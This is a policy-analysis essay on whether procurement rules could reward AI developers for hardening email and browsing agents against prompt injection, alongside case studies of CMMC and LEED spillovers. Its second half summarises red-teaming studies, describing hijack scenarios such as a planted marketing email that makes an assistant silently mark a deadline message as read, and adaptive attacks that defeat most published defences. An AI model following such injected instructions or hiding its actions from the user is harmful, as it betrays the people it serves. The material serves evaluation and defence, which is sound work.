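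Surveys of readiness had mixed results. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two industry surveys from August 2026, by Kiteworks and CyberSheath, in which contractors had become more confident that they complied but less able to prove it. Outside assessment was supposed to close this gap. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a Redspin survey in which most respondents had a certificate or were still working towards one. Their spending on security had hardly changed.

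All three companies sell services to contractors that need to comply, so their respondents probably care more about compliance than the average contractor does. Still, Redspin's result suggests that the threat of exclusion can influence firms even when the buyer postpones the deadline. These firms may expect the rule to return, or they may already have paid for most of the work.

By the end of October, a Pentagon task force had set out several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Hive Systems says these included clearer guidance for assessors, better marking of documents, credit for work done under other security schemes and narrower outside assessments. The Pentagon had not approved any of them. It also asked for ideas on "optimizing self-attestation", according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents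 small businesses within the government. Given the 2019 audit and the 2022 survey, self-attestation seems unlikely to work without many more checks.

The Cyber AB, which oversees the assessors, insists that nothing can replace outside verification. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the record of self-attestation supports it. Davies made a different criticism, that "compliance doesn't equal security", because an assessment covers a contractor's defences only on the day it takes place. This is a good objection to relying on occasional audits, but it applies even more strongly to relying on occasional statements by the contractor.

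The audits and surveys measured compliance, not whether compliant contractors suffered fewer successful attacks. CMMC covers the contractor's own systems rather than the products it sells, so a supplier could pass every assessment and still sell an email agent that follows instructions from anyone who emails it. This gap matters because a 2025 law directs the Pentagon to base its AI security rules on CMMC.

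### Green buildings in California

Advocates of high standards hope that a rule for government purchases will also change what private customers get. Schoemaker says that companies often extend the practices they develop for government contracts to their commercial work, and that NIST's cybersecurity framework has become a worldwide standard. But a framework can spread for many reasons, including its usefulness. The most careful test of whether a purchasing rule causes this kind of spread is Simcoe and Toffel's *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (2014).

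During the 2000s, many American cities required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard. Most chose LEED, a scheme run by the non-profit US Green Building Council. LEED awards points for a building's design features and environmental performance, and buildings with more points get higher grades. A developer can earn points cheaply by installing bicycle racks or expensively by cleaning up polluted land. Architects, engineers and other building professionals can become LEED Accredited Professionals by passing an exam.

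Simcoe and Toffel studied whether private developers also built more LEED buildings in cities that had such a rule, even though the rule didn't apply to them. They collected data on 735 Californian cities from 2001 to 2008. Simply comparing cities with and without a rule would have been misleading, because the cities that adopted rules were larger, richer, better educated and more concerned about the environment. Developers there might have built more green buildings anyway.

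#### Matching similar cities

The researchers first compared cities that had a rule with similar cities that didn't. They grouped cities by population and by the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a rough measure of how green the residents were. They dropped any group that didn't contain both kinds of city, then weighted the remaining cities so that both sides had the same mix of groups. For example, if a group contained two cities with a rule and ten without, each of the ten counted as a fifth of a city.

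This left 26 cities with a rule and 180 without. Although the researchers had matched only on population and Prius ownership, the two sets no longer differed significantly in income, education or the number of solar installations. This makes it more plausible that the sets were also alike in ways nobody measured, but doesn't prove it. The researchers had to leave out California's four largest cities because no other cities resembled them.

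Cities with a rule had 2.1 more private LEED registrations a year than the matched cities, an increase of 30% according to Simcoe and Toffel. By registering a building, a developer declares that it intends to get the building certified. These cities also gained 9.2 more accredited professionals a year, an increase of 22%, although the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

A city council that likes green buildings may also favour private developers who propose them, perhaps by approving their plans faster. To avoid this problem, the researchers compared 80 neighbouring cities that had no rule of their own with 291 similar cities elsewhere. The neighbouring cities had 12% more private registrations and 10% more accredited professionals. A council has no power over planning decisions in the next city, so favouritism can't easily explain this result.

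NBER's *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings* (2013), an earlier version of the study, reported that LEED spread nearly twice as fast in cities with a rule as in similar cities without one. The later estimate of 30% is the better one to use, but the large drop suggests that the estimate depends a good deal on how the researchers compare cities.

#### Following cities over time

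Matching can't rule out permanent differences between cities that the data don't capture. The researchers dealt with these by comparing each city with itself before and after the rule. Their panel model, which follows the same cities from year to year, is

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + β × (years since adoption)ᵢₜ + γXᵢₜ + εᵢₜ.

Here Yᵢₜ is the number of new private registrations, or of newly accredited professionals, in city i in year t. αᵢ accounts for everything about a city that stays the same, and λₜ accounts for anything that affected every city in a given year, such as the growing popularity of LEED. Xᵢₜ is the amount of new construction, and εᵢₜ is whatever the model doesn't explain. β is how much Yᵢₜ rises with each year since the rule began.

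For accredited professionals in neighbouring cities, β was 0.24, which means 0.24 extra professionals in the first year, 0.48 in the second and 0.72 in the third. The effects on both registrations and professionals were statistically significant in neighbouring cities. In the cities that adopted the rules, the effects were positive but not statistically significant, perhaps because there were only 26 such cities. This is awkward, since the direct effect ought to be easier to find than the effect on neighbouring cities.

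The researchers also checked whether trends already differed between cities before the rules began. Trends in private registrations did not, but professionals in neighbouring cities were already getting accredited faster than elsewhere. Simcoe and Toffel suggest this was because people heard about the rules while councils were still debating them, but something else may have been encouraging accreditation in those areas.

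#### Which came first, the builders or the experts?

Simcoe and Toffel think the rules broke a deadlock. Developers didn't want to plan a LEED building without experienced architects and contractors, who had little reason to learn about LEED until developers wanted it. A city that needed green buildings became these professionals' first LEED customer, and private developers could then hire them too.

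This explanation requires that more professionals lead to more buildings and vice versa. A simple correlation can't separate the two effects, so the researchers used instrumental variables, which change the supposed cause and affect the outcome only through it.

To estimate how accredited professionals affected private building registrations, the researchers used the rules of cities 25 to 50 miles away. Architects and contractors often work at that distance, so a rule in a distant city could increase the number of professionals available locally. The researchers assumed that the rule would not influence local developers in any other way. On that assumption, a roughly 2.7-fold increase in nearby professionals led to 0.56 more private registrations in a city by 2008. To estimate the reverse effect, they used the amount of new construction and found that each private registration led to about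 three more accredited professionals in the same city.

The assumption about distant cities could be wrong, since a large developer might build in several cities, learn about LEED from a rule in one of them and use it everywhere, without any help from local professionals. But two other explanations fit the data less well. If the rules worked by making people aware of LEED, they should have had more effect in greener cities, but they didn't. If they worked by making suppliers cheaper, the effect should have been larger in small cities, where there was less competition to begin with, but it wasn't.

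#### Would the same thing happen with AI security?

Simcoe and Toffel note that their study measured how many developers adopted the standard, not how much energy their buildings saved. They cite another study of 121 certified projects that used 25% to 30% less energy than the national average, but those projects had volunteered their data. So even here, the evidence that firms sought a certificate is stronger than the evidence that the product improved.

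This gap matters more when there is an adversary, because attackers adapt. A bicycle rack that earns a LEED point this year will still be there next year. Private buyers might adopt a government standard for email agents as quickly as developers adopted LEED, but they could all still end up with agents that resist only last year's attacks.

Private developers also had their own reasons to want a certificate. LEED buildings have rents about 3% to 5% higher and may cost less to run. The design work and paperwork cost roughly $30,000 for a typical project, so a developer that knew how to get a building certified could recover the cost from tenants. Buyers of AI agents may not pay extra for a certificate unless they have good reason to trust it.

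The government is a large customer in construction, accounting for about 26% of spending on maintenance and repair. By contrast, Schoemaker puts federal contracts for AI at $3.3 billion in 2022, out of more than $760 billion in all federal contracts. Federal spending on AI has grown greatly since then, but so has the private market. LEED was also a new standard that was already spreading, so the cities were encouraging something many developers were ready to adopt.

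A pass mark gives suppliers no reason to exceed it. Simcoe and Toffel add that it can lower quality among the best suppliers, because those that would have done better may do just enough to pass.

The growth in expertise is more likely to carry over. To become accredited, an architect needed about $350 and perhaps 20 hours of study, plus a preparation course, and could use the knowledge for any client. Similarly, people who learn to attack and defend AI agents for a government buyer could later work for private firms. But they would need much more training than the architects did, and would have to keep learning as attacks changed. CMMC's shortage of assessors suggests that a buyer has to keep its promises if it wants people to acquire these skills.

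| Case | Rule | Who checked | What suppliers did | Evidence that the rule caused it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption modules | Federal agencies must use validated modules | Accredited laboratories, with government review | Corrected flaws during testing, in 61% of modules by about 2011 | Good for the repairs, but no sign that new modules arrived with fewer flaws | Testing, repairs and long waits |
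| STU-III telephone | No general rule; the NSA sponsored competing designs and the Pentagon bought in bulk | The NSA | Three firms built products, and the price fell by about 80% | Prices before and after, with no comparison group | About $2,000 per telephone, after years of research |
| Defence contractors | Contractors must follow NIST's security controls | Mostly the contractors themselves; the Pentagon suspended general outside assessment in July 2026 | Many claimed to comply but didn't; some sought certificates | Audits and surveys, with no comparison group | $14,300 a year for self-assessment or $37,000 for certification, plus the controls |
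| Green buildings | Cities' own new buildings must meet a standard, usually LEED | LEED's certification programme | Private registrations rose by about 30% and accredited professionals by about 22% | Matched cities, panel data and instrumental variables | About $30,000 in design and paperwork for a typical project, plus construction |

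## Can tests tell a hardened AI system from a weak one?

A laboratory can check an encryption module against a list of right answers, but a tester can't do that with an email agent. To find out how well the agent resists attack, a buyer has to attack it or pay someone else to. The case for high standards depends on how well such tests distinguish hardened products from weak ones. If weak products pass as often as hardened ones, suppliers may still compete fiercely to pass, but no contract is large enough to make hardening profitable.

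Tests run since 2025 suggest that a capable attacker can expose large differences between AI systems. Replaying known attacks or asking suppliers for their own figures is cheaper, but mostly fails to reveal those differences.

### What a tester has to decide

The tester first has to choose a goal for the attacker. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a single marketing email and tries to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read. The attack counts only if the assistant's reply gives the user no sign that anything went wrong.

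Test results depend heavily on the attacker's goal. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, tested one agent against attacks with five goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, according to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, but the rate varied widely by goal. Because an average gives the harmless email as much weight as the ransom, a buyer would do better to set a separate limit on the attack success rate for each kind of harm it cares about.

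Attackers also differ in what they know. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on MELON, a defence that runs an agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent still tries to take the same actions. An automated attacker that knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one that knew exactly how it worked succeeded 95% of the time. A standard should assume that attackers know how the defence works, since a criminal can buy the product and study it.

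Test results are fairly easy to score when the attacker wants the agent to take a particular action, because software can check whether the agent took it. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) counted an attack as successful only if the agent used the right tool with almost exactly the right details. Jailbreaks are harder to score, because someone must decide whether the text is harmful.

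Even with perfect scoring, the same results can look good or bad depending on what the tester counts. In Gray Swan's competition, attackers succeeded in 0.5% of their attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the lowest rate of any model. But they succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios, or 35%. A standard that allows a 1% success rate would pass this model on the first measure and fail it on the second. The second measure is closer to what matters to a real attacker, who usually needs to succeed only once.

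### One chance in a hundred, a hundred times

Suppose each hostile email has a 1% chance of making the agent leak a secret, and an attacker sends 100 of them at almost no cost. If the tries are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of getting at least one leak.

The same arithmetic shows how a short test can mislead a buyer. An agent that leaks 1% of the time has a 37% chance of getting through 100 emails without a leak. A much better agent, which leaks 0.1% of the time, has a 90% chance. If the pass mark is no leaks in 100 emails, the test has a discriminating power of 0.54. That is useful, but more than a third of the weaker agents would still pass. A buyer would need to see about 300 emails without a leak to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%.

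Real tries are not independent, however. When CAISI repeated each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% after one try to 80% after all 25. If each try had had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have worked. At least one of the five attacks presumably almost never worked, even when repeated.

An attacker who learns from his failures has the opposite effect. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a group of cooperating AI agents to attack Google's Gemini 4 Argon model in 100 scenarios. The attackers succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 queries. With at most 170 more queries, they succeeded in another 21 of the remaining 87. The success rate rose even though the easiest scenarios were gone, probably because the attackers had learned what came close. So testers can't reliably calculate the risk from 1,000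 tries by testing just one. The standard has to specify a number of tries, and the tester has to make them.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

The cheapest attack test uses a fixed collection of known attacks. It is the same for every supplier, and a computer can run it overnight. But the attacks were chosen because they worked on older systems, and suppliers can train their products to resist those particular attacks, so a good score may mean only that the product recognises them.

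In January 2025, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, showed how much more often attacks can succeed when they are developed for a specific model. It tested an agent built on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the most resistant models on a public benchmark called AgentDojo. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI's staff and British government testers then developed new attacks for this model using some of the benchmark's office tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on other office tasks that the testers had set aside, and the new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging systems.

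Nasr and colleagues also attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Some defences added instructions to the model, some trained it on examples of attacks, some filtered its inputs, and some relied on a secret check. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack method they thought most likely to work and let it adjust to the defence. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. MetaSecAlign, which had been trained to resist injections, failed against 2% of fixed attacks but 96% of those that adjusted. PIGuard, the most resistant filter, still failed 71% of the time.

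The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 human attackers. On a subset of the scenarios, the humans collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

These results weaken the case for basing a standard on a fixed set of attacks, but they don't show that the defences were worthless. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to test whether each defence could fail, not how much effort beating it would take. A defence that turns a one-minute attack into a one-week attack would look useless by this measure, although many buyers would pay for it. Nasr and colleagues also warn that the figures for different defences are not comparable.

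The gap can be smaller with other attackers and models. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best fixed attack on each of several defences with the best adaptive one. On one small model, the average attack success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Several defences that looked strongest against fixed attacks failed up to half the time against adaptive ones, so the fixed test was a poor guide to both which defences were best and how good they were. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness across many kinds of AI system in *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, a survey of AI governance research.

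A failed adaptive attack is also hard to interpret, because the attacker may have been bad at it. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method of training agents to resist injection, tried an automated attack meant to improve with practice. Against most of the systems tested, the attack never succeeded, so it had no successes to learn from. The paper therefore doesn't count these failures as evidence of robustness. A tester can guard against this problem by running the same attack on a product with no defences. If the undefended product also survives, the test was too weak to reveal anything.

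### Can a good test separate strong models from weak ones?

Gray Swan's competition suggests that tests can tell a hardened AI system from a weak one. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 17-fold difference. The organisers hid the models' names from the attackers, and most models faced a similar number of people, so uneven effort probably doesn't explain the gap. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more capable models were not always more secure, so a buyer can't use a model's capability as a substitute for a security test.

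The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, but attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. So every strong product will get nearly full marks on a test made up of attacks that beat weak products, and the test won't help a buyer choose between the strong ones.

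By late 2026, the competition's own attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, according to Kurakin and colleagues. All of these models would have passed a standard based on those attacks. Yet Google's strongest automated attacker succeeded in at least some scenarios against each of the four Gemini models it was tested on.

The following table shows the share of 100 scenarios in which each model resisted. The weaker attacker used Gemini 3.6 Flash, and the stronger one used Gemini 4 Argon.

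| Model under attack | Weaker attacker, 150 queries | Stronger attacker, 150 queries | Stronger attacker, up to 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 1% | 1% |

If the pass mark were 75%, three models would pass against the weaker attacker, but only Gemini 4 Argon would pass against the stronger one. Gemini 3.8 Flash looks about three quarters as good as Gemini 4 Argon against the weaker attacker, yet a better attacker can beat Gemini 3.8 Flash in 90 out of 100 scenarios.

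A stronger attacker doesn't always make a better test, though. When the attacker uses the full number of queries, the bottom four models can't be told apart, whereas the weaker attacker's results show that Gemini 3.6 Flash is the best of them. If the pass mark were 99%, all seven models would fail against the stronger attacker, so even a supplier that could greatly improve its product might see no point in trying. A useful test needs an attacker strong enough to beat products just below the pass mark, and a pass mark that suppliers can reach.

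These figures don't measure the chance that a real product would leak data. The attackers' goals were random, mostly harmless actions, such as recording someone's blood pressure while the agent was booking a tutor. Kurakin and colleagues chose them to measure whether a model follows injected instructions, separately from whether it recognises a dangerous request. Google also switched off the defences that normally surround its models. In a smaller test of Gemini 3.6 Flash with those defences on, a different attacker succeeded in only 6 of 80 scenarios. That attacker had only 25 queries and the scenarios were different, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the defences. The lower success rate is still a good reason to test the finished product. Google compared its models only with ones whose weights are public, so the results don't show how Gemini 4 Argon ranks against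 its main commercial rivals.

### When the scoring is wrong

A test can reward the wrong supplier even if its attacks are excellent. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) had a group of small AI models make 225 jailbreak attempts each on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The attackers asked for a phishing email, instructions for making explosives, and help breaking into a computer. Each target then scored the other's responses.

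The automated scores were 60.9% for GPT-4o and 40.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, which makes both look unsafe. One researcher then read every response scored as a success, looking for concrete steps that someone could use to do harm. The researcher found them in 103 of GPT-4o's 225 responses, an "effective harm rate" of 45.8%, and in none of Claude's. GPT-4o, which did the automated scoring, had often counted Claude's neatly organised refusals as compliance.

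A purchasing rule that rejected any model with a jailbreak rate above 30% would have excluded both models, although only one had given harmful help. It would also give suppliers an incentive to make refusals shorter and less structured, which could improve their scores without making their models any safer.

The 0% depends on the judgment of one reader, who kept no record of individual decisions. But three other automated graders, using published criteria, also found a large difference. The two that scored every response put GPT-4o at 43% to 44% and Claude at 5% to 12%. Both models were out of date by mid-2026, so the study is useful as evidence about scoring rather than for choosing a model to buy.

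Riegler and colleagues argue that vendors' benchmarks can mislead buyers by making a system look either better or worse than it is. Their experiment didn't examine any vendor's benchmark, and it only showed a test making a model look worse than it was. Nasr and colleagues provide better evidence of the opposite error, since most of the 12 defences they studied had looked far better in their developers' tests than they turned out to be. Together, the two studies make the claim plausible and suggest that a buyer can't correct for the problem by marking every supplier's figures down by the same amount.

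### What vendors disclose when buyers ask

Many public buyers ask the vendor to fill in a form instead of running attack tests. The GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly local and state governments in the United States, publishes one with 23 open-ended questions about an AI product. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people, 9 from vendors and 10 from public agencies.

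Of the 39 forms, 21 gave no performance results, even though the form asks for them. Others gave a number without explaining where it came from, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". One vendor answered the performance question by stating how much time its product saved on writing reports. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, and no form earned the top score for describing how the vendor had tested its product. Vendors were much better at explaining what their products were for.

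Some vendors withheld details because public records laws might let competitors read their answers. Others had built their products on another company's model and didn't know how it had been trained. So a careful vendor and a careless one could easily submit equally vague forms.

The vendors wanted the forms to bring them publicity and help them stand out from competitors. One small firm hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Most vendors also supported more rigorous evaluation, often because they thought it would set their products apart. In the interviews, the researchers raised the possibility of badges, preferred listings and faster contracts, but they did not report how many vendors wanted each. The support for rigorous evaluation suggests that some vendors would welcome a test that their rivals might fail. But the interviewees came from organisations already involved with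 the coalition, and it's easy for vendors to support rigorous evaluation before they see their own results.

The study looked at AI products in general rather than at resistance to attack. Vendors' answers about security would probably be no better, because admitting a weakness in a public document also reveals it to attackers.

### How to make a test harder to game, and what it costs

The obvious remedy is to keep the attacks secret and replace them often. Gray Swan published its testing software but withheld most of the successful attacks, and planned new scenarios for each round. Gray Swan held six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI developer Reflection. In the round that Dziemian and colleagues studied, the $40,000 prize fund came to less than $5 per successful attack, though the organisers also had to build the scenarios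 and pay to run the models.

A supplier that fails a secret test can't easily check whether the result was fair or find out what to fix, and repairs were the main benefit of the encryption programme. Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models, which helps the developers harden them but makes those attacks less useful for future tests. Attacks are also hard to keep secret when the model runs on the supplier's computers, because the tester has to send them there. Each set of attacks can probably be used only a few times. If the attacks change every time, a score from March may not be comparable with one from September. To deal with this, the tester can include one old, unhardened product in every round and check whether its score has changed.

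Outside attackers are useful because they have no stake in the product and try things its developers didn't think of. But the result depends on which attackers take part. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled people influenced the results disproportionately. An obscure supplier's product might attract only beginners and pass for that reason. Paying the same team to test each product for the same number of hours would be fairer, but it would cost more and burden small suppliers more heavily if they had to pay.

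Human attackers may no longer be enough. Kurakin and colleagues think human testers will soon stop finding weaknesses in the best models, while automated attackers get better as AI models improve. A buyer that wants a demanding test will therefore need access to a leading model, which it may have to get from a company whose products it is testing.

Products change, so a passing result can go out of date even if attackers don't improve. In the table above, Gemini 3.8 Flash did about as well as its predecessor, so buyers can't assume that an update brings better security. But a full test like Google's can take 32,000 queries to the product, plus the cost of running the attackers, and a supplier might release an update every few weeks. If customers had to wait for each result, they would be stuck with old versions, as some buyers of encryption modules are. A buyer could instead let suppliers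 release updates immediately, run a short test within days to catch any serious decline, and repeat the full test once or twice a year. Some weak versions would be in use for a while before anyone noticed.

Testers should also publish their methods, including the attacker's goals, the number of tries and the scoring rules. Riegler and colleagues want the scoring software to be open to audit too. An audit would have exposed the problem with Claude's refusals. Publishing methods makes it easier for suppliers to tune their products to the test, but this matters much less if the attacks themselves stay secret and adapt to each product. Publication also helps criminals. Most researchers who build strong automated attackers keep them private for this reason, according to Kurakin and colleagues, who could find only one public tool to compare with their own. Out of 80 scenarios, the public tool succeeded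 in 2 and theirs succeeded in 6. A small buyer relying on free software would have missed most of the weaknesses that Google found.

#### Requiring a safer design

A buyer can avoid some of these difficulties by setting rules for how the product works instead of how it scores. For example, a buyer could require that software outside the model block the email agent from writing to any address a person hasn't approved. A tester can check this without inventing clever attacks, because the message either goes out or it doesn't. NIST says in a Federal Register notice (2026) that organisations have begun to use such measures, including least privilege, to protect AI agents.

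These designs have held up better than most other defences, although the tests have been small. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent, which checks each of an agent's actions against a set of rules. Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to get round it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. But the researchers tried only one such attack, made by hand, on a small model, and they say a better one might work. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes a defence with a mathematical proof that untrusted text can't authorise an action. In a test with 30 scenarios, no adaptive attacker got untrusted text to authorise one. But the proof doesn't cover everything the model writes, and about 6% of injections in a fixed set still succeeded.

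Stricter designs make the product less useful or more expensive. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, one of the strictest, completed 77% of its tasks under attack without letting any injections through, while an undefended agent completed 84%. CaMeL also processed about 2.8 times as much text, which makes each completed task about three times as expensive. That could be worth paying for a bank but not for a firm with few secrets. Some designs also require the supplier to rebuild its agent from scratch.

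Design rules can fail too. The software has to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and most designs treat whatever the user enters as trusted. If an employee pastes a stranger's message into a request, the agent may treat the stranger's instructions as the employee's own. Many designs are also better at blocking forbidden actions than at stopping secrets from leaking through permitted ones. An email agent might be unable to write to a stranger but still put confidential prices into a reply to an approved customer. Inspectors could quickly check the list of approved addresses, but they would need a skilled attacker to find that leak.

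## Do AI developers compete on resistance to attack?

Anthropic competes on resistance to attack, at least in what it publishes. It reports how often attackers hijack its models, uses outside testers, and prints its rivals' worse results next to its own. OpenAI, Google and the developers of open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) have published less, and in forms that are hard to compare. Models have become harder to hijack since 2025, but there is much less evidence that customers pay for this.

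### What developers publish

Developers usually report the results of security tests in a system card, a document released with a new model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, a single strong attack in a Gray Swan benchmark had a 4.7% chance of success. That rose to 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did worse, with rates as high as 92%. Anthropic could therefore claim a lead over its rivals even though a persistent attacker would probably succeed against its model.

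In February 2026, Anthropic published separate attack success rates for different uses of Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had got through 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with Anthropic's safeguards on. Firms seldom publish such unfavorable figures about their own products, which makes these figures easier to believe.

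No other large developer gave as much detail. VentureBeat compared the companies' safety documents in mid-2026. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 had one prompt injection test, which covered the connectors that link a model to outside services. The test used known attacks and gave a single score, so customers couldn't see how much an attacker would gain by trying again. Google's documents for its Gemini 3 models had no prompt injection test. Meta used AgentDojo, whose standard attacks CAISI had already shown to be much weaker than new ones.

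OpenAI and Google have both published more since then. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections but only 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive in material the model reads and are the kind an email agent mostly faces. Google's researchers published the demanding study by Kurakin and colleagues, which compared Google's models only with open-weight ones. Neither company's figures can be compared with Anthropic's, because the tests differ.

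Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, argue that a developer that documents its models' limitations gives regulators, litigants and competitors a list of its weaknesses, while a competitor that says little avoids this exposure. A firm with bad test results therefore has good reason to withhold them, while a firm with good results has reason to publish them alongside its rivals'. Anthropic's openness fits this pattern, though a company that simply believed in disclosure would behave the same way.

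Even Anthropic hasn't made security a main selling point. Boris Cherny, who created its coding product Claude Code, called resistance to prompt injection the most exciting thing about Claude Opus 5, but conceded that it was "a bit buried in the system card" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic would probably have featured it more prominently if it expected security to win many customers.

### Anthropic's lead over its rivals

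By mid-2026, Claude models scored so close to the maximum on Gray Swan's older benchmark that it no longer distinguished them from one another or from competitors' models. Anthropic stopped reporting it and adopted a harder one, which Gray Swan had built with CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. The attacks in the new benchmark came from public contests, and the attackers' goals included stealing data and making payments. Anthropic could have looked good by keeping the old benchmark, which suggests that it wanted more than a good image, but the new one also made its lead visible again.

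The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. The September version had more scenarios and attacks than the July version, so figures can be compared only within a column.

| Model | Developer | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | – | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% | – |
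| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | – | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | – | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% | – |

Anthropic adds that most of the other rival models in the September test had rates between 24% and 53%.

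Anthropic chose to report this benchmark, and Gray Swan also supplies Anthropic with a testing tool, so neither is disinterested. But the test conditions probably favoured the rivals. Claude ran without its special protections against injection, while the other models ran on their public services, which may have had similar protections. Anthropic also said that Gemini 3.1 Pro's July result was not directly comparable, because contestants had produced the test material by attacking that model. The tenfold gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is too large for small differences in method to explain.

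OpenAI's results also show how much the choice of test matters. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reported that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness evaluations. That month, Anthropic reported that attackers could succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol about as often as against its predecessor.

### Have models improved on the same test?

Anthropic's July card provides the cleanest comparison over time because it reports results for four Claude models on the same scenarios. These are the shares of attack attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before acting and had no extra safeguards. The models are listed in order of release, from late May to July 2026.

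| Model | Coding | Operating a computer | Browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |

Opus 5 was about 8 to 13 times as resistant as Opus 4.8, a large improvement for two months. Some of that improvement may not be real, because Gray Swan's automated attacker in the coding test had practised on earlier models, so its attacks may have suited them better. Anthropic had previously invited people to attack its newest model directly and reported the results, but it was still setting up that programme for Opus 5 when the card came out.

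Comparing one card with the next is harder. In September, Anthropic again reported results from the 40-scenario coding test. Attacks on Sonnet 5 still succeeded only 0.3% of the time, but the rate for Opus 5 had risen from 0.56% to 2.68%. Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, had a rate of 9.70%, although Mythos 5's rate had been 0.45% in July.

A likely explanation is that Anthropic had started testing the models with the filters that stop people using them for hacking or biological weapons. When a filter flags a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Opus 4.8 had done much worse on the coding test in July. Anthropic lists Opus 5 and Fable 5 among the models it tested with this fallback, but not Sonnet 5, whose score didn't change. If this explanation is right, a safeguard against misuse made the coding agents easier to hijack. But it is far from certain, because Anthropic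 found no such effect on the contest-based benchmark, where the fallback model resisted attacks about as well as the newer ones.

The browsing results attracted the most attention. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called the result "a big deal". Most of this resistance comes from the safeguards, which inspect incoming content and block dangerous actions. They cut the attack success rate for the much weaker Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%. A firm that rents the model alone and builds its own email agent may not get these safeguards.

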